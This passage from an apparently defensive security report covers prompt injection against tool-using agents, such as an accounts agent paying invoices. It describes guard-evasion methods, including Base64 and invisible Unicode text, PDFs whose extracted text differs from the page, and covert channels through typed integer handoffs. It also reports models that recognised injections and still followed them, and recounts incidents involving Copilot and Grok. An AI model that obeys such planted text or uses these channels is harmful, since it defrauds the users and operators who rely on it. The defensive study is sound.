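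The newest measurement is in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, for which Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026. They ran 45 attack scenarios through 11 agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) and through OpenAI's interface without a framework. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a call that served the attacker, or if a test server received a request. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded. The planted secret reached the test server in 255 runs, or about 3% of those with a verdict. This is a minimum, because many of the attacker's tools only recorded the call and sent nothing over the network.

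Success rates varied most by model, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the twelve set-ups fell between 23% and 26%. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable in both 2025 benchmarks, but that no longer holds generally. The three newest Anthropic models in the test were all below 2%, although Mistral Large 3, at 43.7%, did worse than its predecessor.

Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the differences mainly to how much each company invests in alignment. They also note that the scenarios use published techniques, which some models may have seen in training. The 0.4% figure is therefore good evidence about known attacks but weaker evidence about attackers who adapt to the model. Recognising an attack does not always stop a model from following it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection but still made the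 call the attacker wanted.

### Inspecting every node in canonical form

A canonical form is a single agreed way to write each object. The application parses the incoming record once, with a strict parser that rejects duplicate keys, unknown fields and values that do not fit the schema. It then rewrites the record in canonical form and gives only that version to the guard, the model and the payment software, so they no longer interpret the original bytes differently. *I-JSON*, an IETF proposal for a stricter profile of JSON, records that groups designing cryptographic protocols were already forbidding duplicate keys because of security vulnerabilities.

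This step ensures that the guard receives the right text, but the guard may still misjudge it. (Text inside an encoded string or a file needs decoding first.) Checking more nodes also produces more false alarms. If a guard wrongly flags each harmless string with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags at least one of *n* harmless strings is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% per string would have a 26% chance of stopping a harmless invoice with thirty line descriptions. A company should therefore measure false positives per invoice, not per string.

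Tool definitions are especially hard to filter because they legitimately contain instructions to the model. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found operational constraints in 77% of parameter descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that checked tool descriptions for instruction patterns, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only told the model to use a related tool instead.

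Stacking more defences can also reduce performance. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a study in which a full set of MCP protections raised false positives to 21.6% and lowered task success from 93.5% to 78.4%.

### Pinning and reviewing tool definitions

A server can show a harmless tool definition during approval and replace it later. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed definitions, explains that clients typically do not recheck the full definition after approval. In Rashidi's tests on three server libraries, MCP never forced a new approval after a definition changed.

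Pinning prevents silent replacement of a tool's description or schema. The client stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of each approved version, recalculates it whenever it loads the tool, and stops if the two hashes differ. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined did this. The two researchers reported the weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. LangChain's maintainers answered that their library should pass the information on unchanged, and the MCP software's maintainers said that protection should come from host-side review of tool calls. In practice, the company that runs the agent has to add the check.

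It also has to take the fingerprint from its own connection. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared versions of 8,900 servers in an MCP registry and found that the registry does not version tool definitions, so it has no record of when one changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) recommends tying each approval to the exact content and rechecking all servers regularly, because checks that focus on servers with a history of changes miss too many changes on other servers.

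Pinning preserves whatever the reviewer approved, including any malicious definition the reviewer missed. Most of the applications in *A First Look* showed users only short summaries by default. A reviewer needs to see the complete definition, with every parameter name, default and enum label, exactly as the model will receive it. A rule against duplicate tool names also helps. The Pydantic AI framework has one, and it blocked the 14 scenarios in which a malicious server reused a legitimate tool's name.

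A server can also change what a tool does without changing its definition, which a hash cannot detect. *ProbeID* (2026) sends test calls and compares the answers with earlier ones. In an experiment with replaced tools, this reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%, but in a separate check it refused only three of seven tools whose behaviour had changed. For the accounts agent, the company could avoid much of this checking by writing its three tool definitions itself and loading none from outside.

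### Discarding fields the task does not need

Removing unneeded text is more reliable than judging whether it is safe. To pay invoice 4417, the agent needs the supplier number, the amount, the account number and the status. An ordinary program can copy these four fields into a new record and drop `notes`, `line_items` and `attachment`. An instruction in a dropped field can't influence the model, however the supplier words it.

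A fixed list of fields works only if the developer knows the task in advance. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have a language model choose the fields. Before each tool call, the model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. After the call, a model extracts only the data that fits. For tasks that need a long text, such as summarising an email, a second module tests whether the text triggers a tool call and removes the part that triggers it.

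Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo. The table compares no defence with extraction followed by the second module. Attack results are for the strongest of three attacks, and task results are for runs without an attack.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
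| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

The protection is strong against these attacks, but the defended Qwen3 agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as it did undefended. Extraction alone reduced task completion less: with it, gpt-oss-120b completed 54.6% of its tasks, and the attack success rate was 4.5%. Unlike the fixed list, extraction still requires a model to read the untrusted text, so an attacker could try to mislead the extractor.

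Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a related pair of filters with GPT-4o. One model removes suspicious content from tool results, and the other removes unnecessary private data from tool call arguments. The result filter alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 57.7% to zero, but task completion without an attack fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. With both filters, completion fell to 58.4%, because the argument filter sometimes removed information that the task required. The argument filter is still worth considering for outside tools, since their parameters may request more data than the tool needs.

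Bhagwatkar and colleagues take the zero partly as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy. They built a sequence of stronger attacks, ending with one that adapts to the defence, and it exposed failures the fixed attacks had missed.

Neither approach checks whether a required value is true. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence would let through a false email address for a payee, because the address has the right format and the agent calls no unauthorised tool. The fixed list for invoice 4417 would likewise let through a false `iban`, because it keeps that field even though it removes every sentence the supplier wrote.

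## Encoded text and attachments

A guard that inspects every string in an invoice can still check different content from what the model uses. A supplier might encode a sentence in `notes`, so that the guard receives meaningless letters while the model decodes the sentence and follows it. The PDF in `attachment` might show one account number on the page while the text extracted for the agent contains another. The same problem occurs when two JSON parsers handle a duplicate key differently.

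### Encoded, invisible and look-alike text

Base64 encodes any data as text, using 64 common characters. Software often uses it, for example to carry a PDF inside a JSON record, so a Base64 string is not suspicious in itself. Many language models can read it.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on text rewritten in Base64 and 18 other ways. They gave each guard 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, in plain text and in every rewritten form. A short line before each rewritten request named the encoding. The table shows how many requests out of 100 the guards blocked.

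| Request | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain text | 23 | 45 |
| Harmful, plain text | 98 | 99 |
| Harmful, Base64 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, invisible tag characters | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, zero-width characters between letters | 83 | 71 |
| Harmful, look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Harmful, full-width letters | 85 | 0 |

Neither guard blocked more than 2 harmful requests in any of the twelve ciphers and byte encodings. Both blocked many more when the requests used look-alike letters, but part of that increase came from blocking such text whether or not it was harmful. Llama Guard also blocked 39 of the harmless requests with look-alike letters.

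These were requests for harmful content, so the results apply only partly to injected instructions to make a payment. The test also doesn't show whether an agent would have obeyed the requests. The general-purpose model behind Llama Guard could decode only 7 of the 19 forms, and the one behind WildGuard only 5. But an agent's model is usually larger than its guard and may decode text that the guard can't.

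Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the guards had failed to read the text or had read it and approved it anyway. They trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful content in a guard's internal activations on plain text, then applied it to the rewritten requests. For text with zero-width characters, about 8 in 100 requests left a readable trace of harmful content in Llama Guard, which still judged them safe. The figure for WildGuard was 7. Better training might correct these errors. For Base64 and the ciphers, the method could not establish whether the guards had decoded anything. (An early analysis suggested that Llama Guard had understood and approved 77% of the requests in one simple cipher, but this turned out to be an artefact.)

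Decoding text before filtering it helps a lot when the encoding is familiar. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a fast prompt filter, caught all 100 harmful Base64 prompts with a decoding step and 7% without it. *DecipherGuard* (2025) stopped 94% of disguised attacks, 36 to 65 percentage points more than the guards it was compared with.

Unicode, the standard list of characters for the world's writing systems, includes many invisible ones. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that tag characters once marked the language of a text and now help to form the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. A model may read a string of them as ordinary letters, while a person sees nothing. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV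 file, and 130 left no visible trace. Other programs may display some of those 130, so an employee can't rely on one program to reveal them all.

### Files with more than one reading

A PDF stores instructions for drawing a page. A program displays the text by drawing the character shapes in the fonts, but a program that extracts the text may instead use a separate table that maps character codes to letters for search and accessibility. The PDF standard does not require the extracted text to match the displayed text.

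Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 reproducible ways in which the text a user sees can differ from the text a model reads. Some add text that the page doesn't show. Others replace visible text, change its reading order or exploit incomplete font data. A filter that looks for hidden text misses this second group because they don't hide any.

In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested seven commercial AI services by asking each to summarize a document or answer a question about it. Each service reported the attacker's version for between 12 and 21 of the 25 mechanisms. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in ten attempts, but most of the successful attacks worked at least eight times. When Liu and Ming removed the mechanisms from the same documents, none of 1,260 runs produced the attacker's version. The planted text consisted of false claims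 and answers, not commands. An invoice could likewise show the right IBAN on screen but give the agent a fraudster's, and a guard that looks for instructions would find none.

The software that prepared the PDF for the model affected exposure more than the model itself did. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 mechanisms through OpenAI's interface but 17 through Microsoft's Azure, while three Anthropic models of different sizes were exposed to the same 15. A company therefore needs to test the whole path by which its agent receives PDFs, and to repeat the test when a supplier changes the software.

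Hidden text can also alter a task without looking like an attack. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a mathematics quiz whose sixth problem appeared only in the PDF's extractable text. Claude and Codex both recognised that the document was odd but solved the hidden problem anyway.

Other formats have similar gaps. A spreadsheet can contain hidden sheets, comments and white text on a white background. A calendar invitation is a text file with named fields, and a calendar program may show only the title, time and place while an agent also reads a long description. Many services shrink images before the model receives them, so an image can change between inspection and use. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes a Google product that showed the user the full-size image while the model received a smaller version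 with different readable content.

### How well guards judge images

Some guards never receive the image. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) discusses the case of a text classifier that gets only a placeholder. Guards that accept images produce many false positives and false negatives. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) found that Llama Guard 4 performed very well on attacks in a single medium but struggled with ciphers that combine text and images.

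False alarms are common too. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested guards on harmless inputs worded like known attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older general-purpose model, wrongly flagged 37% of them, and MiMo-V2.5 flagged 15%. In another test, the benchmark replaced the harmful parts of its inputs with meaningless content, and a guard called MultiGuard still flagged 77% of them on average.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) pairs 9,954 web-page screenshots with user instructions and tests whether a model can detect and locate text that diverts the agent. A model could return the right verdict while pointing to an unrelated part of the page. Some verdicts also stayed the same after the text was changed to agree with the user's instruction. A high detection score for such a guard is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an ordinary invoice with an unfamiliar layout.

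### Two incidents in Microsoft Copilot

In October 2025, the researcher Adam Logue disclosed an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used a spreadsheet. According to Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, white text on several sheets overrode a user's request for a summary and could make Copilot collect recent emails. The data was then sent out through a link in a diagram that Copilot generated. CyberMaterial (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw by disabling links in such diagrams. This blocked that route for the data but did not address the underlying problem, that Copilot treated text the user could not see as instructions.

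A later case shows how hard that problem is to fix. In *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post on the Norwegian blog En Klype Salt, Håkon Måløy describes how hidden instructions in a shared document could make Copilot for Word alter figures in a report. Copilot could also copy the instructions into the new report, which then affected anyone who used it as a source. Måløy reported this to Microsoft in March 2026, and in April Microsoft introduced an editing mode that stopped the original wording of the attack. Within days, Måløy reproduced the behaviour with a different task. In July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5, and Måløy succeeded again the next day with GPT-5.6. He published the general method, without the wording, after a 144-day coordination period.

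Criminals have also begun to use hidden instructions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

### A canonicalising pipeline

The remedy is to extend the canonical form for JSON records to files and encoded text, so that the agent again uses only what the guard has inspected. For the invoice, the accounts application would take these steps before the model receives anything:

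1. Identify the real file type from the file's contents, and reject a file that does not match its name or declared type.
2. Unpack it within limits. Modern Word and Excel files are ZIP archives that can hold images, comments and further files, so the program caps the total size, the number of files and the depth of nesting.
3. Normalise the characters. The program converts all text to one character encoding, replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones, removes invisible characters and flags words that mix alphabets.
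4. Decode fields that the schema declares as encoded, and try known encodings on other strings that fit them. If the result is itself a file, it goes back to the first step.
5. Extract the text, including comments, hidden sheets, metadata and every field of a calendar invitation.
6. Render each page or image at the size the agent's model will receive, and read it with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text.
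7. Inspect each result, and compare the extracted text with the text that OCR found on the page.

The third step needs more than a standard library function. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* notes that NFKC, a common form of Unicode normalisation, leaves tag characters in place, so a program has to remove them explicitly. AWS found that in Java a single removal pass can create new tag characters from the remaining pieces, so its sample code repeats the removal until the text stops changing. The removal also turns a few flag emoji into plain black flags.

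Removing characters can also destroy evidence. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw and the normalised text and logging each character that the program dropped or replaced. An invoice rarely needs a long run of invisible characters, so finding one may justify a review even if the decoded text looks harmless.

The same applies to PDFs. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built 29,322 synthetic documents, including invoices, and hid instructions in a third of them. PromptGuard, a text classifier that received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the injected files in the test set. The extracted text included the hidden instructions, but PromptGuard had no information that they were invisible on the page. A detector that combined the text with details of the PDF's structure caught 971 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless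 ones. But when Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested it on acrostics, a method of hiding text that they had left out of its training, it ranked the injected file above its harmless twin only 42% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) implements the comparison in the last step. The tool first looks for passages that resemble instructions to a model. It then renders the smallest part of the page that contains each passage, runs OCR on the image and reports any suspicious words that are missing from it. It found the hidden text in all 26 test documents, which used a wide range of hiding methods, and its false-positive rate on 3,402 documents was about 0.092%. But because it compares only passages that resemble instructions, it would miss a substituted account number. An accounts application should run the comparison on the IBAN and the amount on every invoice,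 regardless of the surrounding text.

### Where the pipeline breaks

Nested encodings quickly increase the work. If a program knows *k* encodings and allows up to *d* layers, the number of sequences it might have to try on a string is

$$k + k^2 + \dots + k^d.$$

With twelve encodings and up to three layers, there are 1,884 possible decoding sequences. A program can abandon most of these early because the result isn't readable text. But decoding a cipher that swaps letters for other letters always produces letters, so the program has to check whether each result makes sense.

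Many ordinary strings also look encoded. A Belgian IBAN, for example, has sixteen letters and digits and is therefore valid Base64, although it decodes to meaningless bytes. In AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the company cites nested encodings, computing cost and false positives on product codes as reasons not to decode all input. Bedrock instead lets encoded input through, checks the model's response, and tries to block requests for encoded output. This makes sense for a chat service, where the harm is in the response. It is weaker for the accounts agent, because a `schedule_payment` call prompted by a decoded instruction looks like any other payment. (Encoded data in outgoing calls needs separate limits.)

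Rendering is also slow. Liu and Ming's scanner, which checks a PDF's structure for the 25 mechanisms, took under 0.3 seconds per file, while rendering and OCR took over 20 seconds. The scanner can select files for the slower check, but it should not block them on its own. It raised a high-confidence font warning on 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers, and all 30 warnings that Liu and Ming examined by hand were harmless.

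Size limits can switch off a protection without warning. Gemini 3's web chat resisted all 25 mechanisms in documents of up to 80 pages, apparently because it read the rendered pages. At 120 pages it was exposed to 21 of them. Liu and Ming suggest that the service may switch to text extraction on long documents to save money, and the user isn't notified. A password-protected PDF or an unsupported format creates a similar gap if the application skips the check and passes the file on. It is safer to hold any file that the pipeline can't fully check.

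The guard has to inspect images exactly as the model will receive them, after any resizing. Paubox's *New AI attack uses hidden prompts in images to steal user data* lists Trail of Bits' recommendations, which include limiting the dimensions of uploaded images, showing users the scaled-down version and asking for confirmation before sensitive tool calls.

No list of decoders can cover a private code, because two parties can agree on a new one at any time, or a document can include instructions for decoding it. Encryption also hides text from a filter. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) describes an attack in which the assistant decrypted the instructions with its own code tool after the initial checks. By late August, xAI had not acted on the June report, and Google had improved Gemini but not fully closed the gap. A guard on every tool result could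 have inspected the decrypted text, but when a model decodes text as it reads, there is no tool result to inspect.

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical result by Fairoze and colleagues showing that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate adversarial from harmless prompts in every case. Fairoze and colleagues used the idea to build prompts that defeated four production systems and fourteen open guards.

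### Refusing, converting or isolating files

Refusing unfamiliar formats is the easiest option. The accounts application could accept only PDFs below a certain size and reject archives, spreadsheets and encoded text in `notes`. Bedrock lets developers define encoded content as a forbidden topic. Refusal works against formats that nobody has studied, and it suits an agent with one narrow task. A general office assistant would have to turn away too many legitimate files. Refusal also does nothing about the many gaps in PDF, the accepted format.

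The application can reduce those gaps by rendering each page as an image, reading it with OCR and discarding the original file. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against differences between the page and the extracted text, provided the service applies it to every document. OCR still picks up instructions printed visibly on the page, and may pick up some text that people can't see. Murray found that OCR could read near-white text on a white background, and had to blur low-contrast areas to prevent this. OCR can also misread digits. Check digits catch most such errors in an IBAN, but an amount has none. Extracting the text directly would take less processing and be more exact, but it would keep any text the attacker hid and discard the evidence that it was hidden.

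A third option is to let only a quarantined model read the file. This second model has no tools, and it returns a few typed values, such as the invoice number and amount, to the main model, which has them. An instruction in the PDF may still mislead the quarantined model, but it can't make that model send an email or schedule a payment, and the main model never reads it. This is the only option of the three that still helps against visible instructions and private codes in an accepted file, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise them. The returned values can still be false, and they can carry a limited amount of information chosen by the attacker. If a returned field is free text, such as an invoice summary, the supplier may still be able to pass an instruction to the main model.

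## How much a number or an enum can carry

How well a quarantined model protects the accounts agent depends on how much information its typed values can carry to the privileged model, which chooses the actions. Capacity is the most that an answer could carry, measured in bits. If an answer can take *N* different values, its capacity is

$$C = \log_2 N.$$

*NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns 0, 1, 2 or 3. An observer can learn at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits about its secret input. The average is only 0.5 bits, because the output depends on the secret for just a quarter of the public inputs. The maximum is the safer figure for an agent, since an attacker would pick the most revealing case.

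Blackwell and colleagues measure private data that leaks out of a program. *Quantification of integrity* (2014) defines the counterpart, contamination, as the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs. In the accounts example, this is what a supplier can pass to the privileged model. (A pattern of actions has a capacity too, because an outsider can learn something from which calls an agent makes.)

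### Working out the capacity

Suppose the application asks the quarantined model three questions about the PDF in `attachment`. A boolean states whether the amount matches the invoice record. A four-way enum classifies the document as an invoice, a credit note, a reminder or something else. An integer from 0 to 10 gives the number of pages that are hard to read. Together, the three answers can carry

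$$\log_2 2 + \log_2 4 + \log_2 11 \approx 1 + 2 + 3.46 = 6.46 \text{ bits.}$$

A supplier with complete control of the quarantined model could therefore choose among 2 × 4 × 11 = 88 messages, few enough for a developer to test the privileged model on every one.

A list of 50 integers from 0 to 255 carries 400 bits, or 50 bytes, because each integer carries 8 bits. An English letter takes one byte, so the list has room for a short sentence. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible lists, which is too many for anyone to test them all.

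The type "integer" doesn't limit how much information a value can carry, because there are infinitely many integers. A non-negative integer of up to *d* digits can take 10*ᵈ* values, which is about 3.32 bits per digit. One integer of 121 digits could therefore carry slightly more than the whole list of 50. Many programs store integers in 64 bits, which caps each at eight bytes, but JSON has no such cap and the privileged model receives the digits as text.

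The table gives the capacity of some other values an accounts application might request.

| Value | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean that may also be null | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Date within the next 90 days | 90 | 6.5 bits |
| Any date with a four-digit year | about 3.7 million | 21.8 bits |
| Enum with 1,000 labels | 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| Amount in cents, from 0 to €10,000 | 1,000,001 | 19.9 bits |
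| Decimal from 0 to 1 with two decimal places | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Ordinary 64-bit decimal from 0 to 1 | about 4.6 billion billion | 62 bits |

The last two rows show that a range does little to limit a decimal number unless the schema also limits its precision. Arrays need a maximum length for the same reason. If each item can take *k* values and the array can hold up to *m* items, the number of possible arrays is

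$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^m,$$

so the capacity is slightly more than *m* times that of one item.

Capacities also add up over repeated questions. If the privileged model's history contains the answers about thirty invoices from the same supplier, the three small fields above could pass it a total of 194 bits. Starting a new conversation for each invoice would prevent this.

### The Dual LLM pattern

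Privilege separation is older than language models. Provos and colleagues proposed it in 2003 for operating systems, where a privileged process has full access to sensitive functions and its restricted child processes must go through a narrow interface.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) applied a similar division to agents, using a privileged model and a quarantined model. The privileged model takes the user's request and has access to the tools. Willison assumes that the quarantined model might follow an attacker's instructions at any time. A controller, which is an ordinary program, sits between the two models, runs the tools and stores the results.

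In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller inserts the summary when it displays the reply to the user. The privileged model has handled only the two names, so an instruction in the email can't reach it.

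This works when the agent only has to move or display the text, but not when its next action depends on the text's content. For example, the accounts agent could forward a summary of the PDF, but it couldn't use a different amount in the PDF as a reason to hold a payment.

Willison allowed one exception: if the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. He still called the overall solution "pretty bad", because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake in the controller could let untrusted text through. CaMeL, a later Google DeepMind design, addressed another flaw in the pattern.

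### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) turned this exception into a general method in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. The quarantined model may return integers, decimal numbers, booleans and enums to the privileged model, but no free text. The developer writes and checks every enum label in advance.

The quarantined model can combine these values in objects and arrays. Jacob and colleagues call the complete set of fields a handoff and use structured outputs to make the model follow its schema. Text that the privileged model doesn't need to read can still travel in a variable, as in Willison's design. The privileged model can send any information to the quarantined model, because the quarantined model can't take actions. If the handoff is empty, the method is the same as the stricter form of privilege separation.

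Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three agents whose decisions depend on untrusted text. For each agent, they compared a conventional design with a defended version.

The first agent shops on WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. Product reviews are untrusted, so the quarantined model turns each one into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged model works with the median of each score and the number of reviews. The attacker ends one review with an instruction to leave the page and buy something else.

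The second agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's replies and returns a list of suggested times, each from a fixed set of slots. A description of the meeting goes into a variable that the privileged model can't read. A separate model writes the agent's emails without access to the replies. The other person is the attacker and asks for the user's calendar. Jacob and colleagues put a marker phrase in every calendar event and counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared in an outgoing email.

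The third agent fixes software bugs, and an attacker adds text to the bug report telling it to create an unrelated file. The handoff here is much more elaborate, with one of 52 bug categories, one of three difficulty levels, and a list of possibly relevant places in the code. Each place has a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as code that probably contains the bug. A planner that cannot see the report uses this handoff to write three repair plans. A quarantined judge compares the plans with the report and returns only the number of the best one, which carries at most 1.6 bits. The privileged model then repairs the code using the handoff and the chosen plan.

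| Agent | Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 63.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The defence didn't reduce performance in shopping or scheduling, where a few scores or times contain most of what the agent needs. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to real bug reports relying on ordinary language to explain what a user expected and what happened instead. They also had to test extensively on a separate set of bugs to find a suitable schema, and the method requires at least two models.

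The zeros confirm that the defended agents worked as designed against written instructions. Each case study used an ordinary text instruction, and the handoff has no field that can contain one. None of the attacks tried to send a message through the numbers. An attacker can also make the quarantined model return a false value of the right type, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their definition of prompt injection.

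### Can integers carry a command?

Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer can't represent a command, because a command needs some free text. This is convincing for a score from 0 to 10, but it isn't true of integers in general, since computers store all text as numbers. A long enough list of integers can carry a command if the receiving model turns the list back into text and follows it.

Jacob and colleagues partly address this by calling for a small maximum array length, to prevent what they call decoding attacks. But in both the scheduling and bug-fixing agents, the quarantined model sets the length of the array, and neither schema's description gives a maximum.

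The scheduling agent's simulated calendars, for example, have nine one-hour slots on each of seven days, so one suggested time carries about 6 bits. A list of up to three times carries about 18 bits. If the list can repeat slots and has no maximum length, 67 entries are enough to exceed 400 bits. An ordinary program could prevent this by removing duplicates and sorting the times, without rejecting any real suggestion. The list would then record only whether each of the 63 slots was present, so it could never carry more than 63 bits.

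The bug-fixing handoff reaches a high capacity with fewer entries. In a repository of 4,000 files with 1,000 lines each, one code region can carry about 34 bits, so twelve regions would carry more than the list of 50 integers. A real repair might well involve twelve places, so a strict limit would probably exclude some useful reports.

An attacker may not be able to use this capacity, because the privileged model receives the numbers as meeting times or line numbers and the handoff has no field for explaining that they mean something else. But no program stops the model from interpreting the numbers as text, and capable models can read many encodings. The safety of a long list therefore depends partly on the model's behaviour, and privilege separation was meant to avoid that dependence. A short list with small ranges has no room for a hidden sentence, however the model behaves.

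Even a small number can expose the model to a lot of text if it is a reference. In the bug-fixing agent, a program replaces each file number with the file's path before the privileged model receives the handoff. This is safe if the repository is trustworthy, as Jacob and colleagues assume. In the accounts agent, the quarantined model could return the number of an earlier invoice, which the privileged model might then open with `get_invoice`. The number might carry only 13 bits, but the privileged model would read everything the supplier had written in that invoice's `notes`. A capacity limit covers only the value itself, so any record the value refers to needs the same protection.

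### Limits on ranges and questions

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) extends typed answers to agents that browse the web. The system replaces the untrusted parts of a page, such as reviews and comments, with labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model about one placeholder at a time and chooses the type of answer as it goes, so a developer doesn't need to design a handoff for every task.

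This flexibility creates a new risk, because the agent could reconstruct hidden text by asking for one letter at a time. The agent's instructions forbid this, but the system also has limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Every integer or decimal answer needs a minimum and maximum, an enum can have at most ten options, and the agent can ask at most five questions about each placeholder in a task. Five enum answers can carry about 17 bits, counting null as a possible answer from the quarantined model. But the agent still chooses the numerical ranges, and an attacker who controls many comments could send a little information through each one.

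The typed answers were enough for most tasks. On ten purpose-built websites, the defended agents performed about as well as undefended ones, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On the software platform GitLab, the defended agents could not do four of 41 kinds of task because those tasks required a name, an email address or the contents of a file. They regained full performance when the system let the quarantined model return text that a user had approved. In a separate test, strengthened attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence and 0% of the time with typed answers. The rate with typed answers rose to 6% when Nikolić and colleagues deliberately labelled one untrusted part of the page as trusted.

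Nikolić and colleagues assume in their security argument that the attacker can make the quarantined model return any answer that fits the requested type and limits. This is a good assumption for the accounts agent too. The developer then doesn't need to estimate how easily a supplier could fool the quarantined model, only to check what the worst permitted answer could do.

### Short text in place of typed values

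*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), by a group that overlaps with the first team, also treats privilege separation as a limit on information but allows short pieces of text. One model, the Explore Agent, reads the untrusted data and the history of the other model, the Safe Agent. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint about what to do next. Because it has the history, it doesn't need to repeat anything the Safe Agent knows. A detector checks each hint for injections, and the system truncates or blocks hints that are too long.

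Hu and colleagues tested this on 232 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2 and a limit of 100 characters per hint. The agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for an undefended agent and none for a privileged model that received no information from the bug report. On a similar set of tasks, Jacob and colleagues' agent had succeeded a third less often with typed values, so even a short explanation in words seems to preserve much of what a typed handoff loses.

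Allowing text hints weakens the guarantee. If a hint can contain any of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, 100 characters carry about 657 bits, and the Safe Agent can read them without decoding. Ordinary injections never succeeded in this test. Hu and colleagues then used another model to search for short malicious hints, and added an instruction to the bug report that made the Explore Agent copy one of them. The detector missed malicious hints in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 tasks (4.7% of the total). The attack failed in all five repetitions of those 11 tasks, so its success seems to depend partly on chance.

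Hu and colleagues also varied the limit on hint length from 50 to 200 characters. Longer hints improved the agent's performance but made attacks more likely to succeed. They state that the design has no formal guarantee, because it assumes that a short injection can't both pass the detector and work on a strong model. The lower performance of typed values is easier to justify for an agent that schedules payments, especially as most invoice tasks need few words.

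These results are consistent with OpenAI's caution that structured outputs reduce the risk without removing it. The company's guide lists both enums and validated JSON among its examples of safer fields, but validated JSON can carry much more information, since an object can pass validation and still contain a long string. The accounts application should check ranges, precision and array lengths in ordinary code, because constrained decoders differ in how much of a schema they enforce. It should then write the accepted values in canonical form. Otherwise the quarantined model could carry extra information, which the capacity sum doesn't include, by varying how it writes a number, such as 100 or 1e2.

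### Subliminal learning

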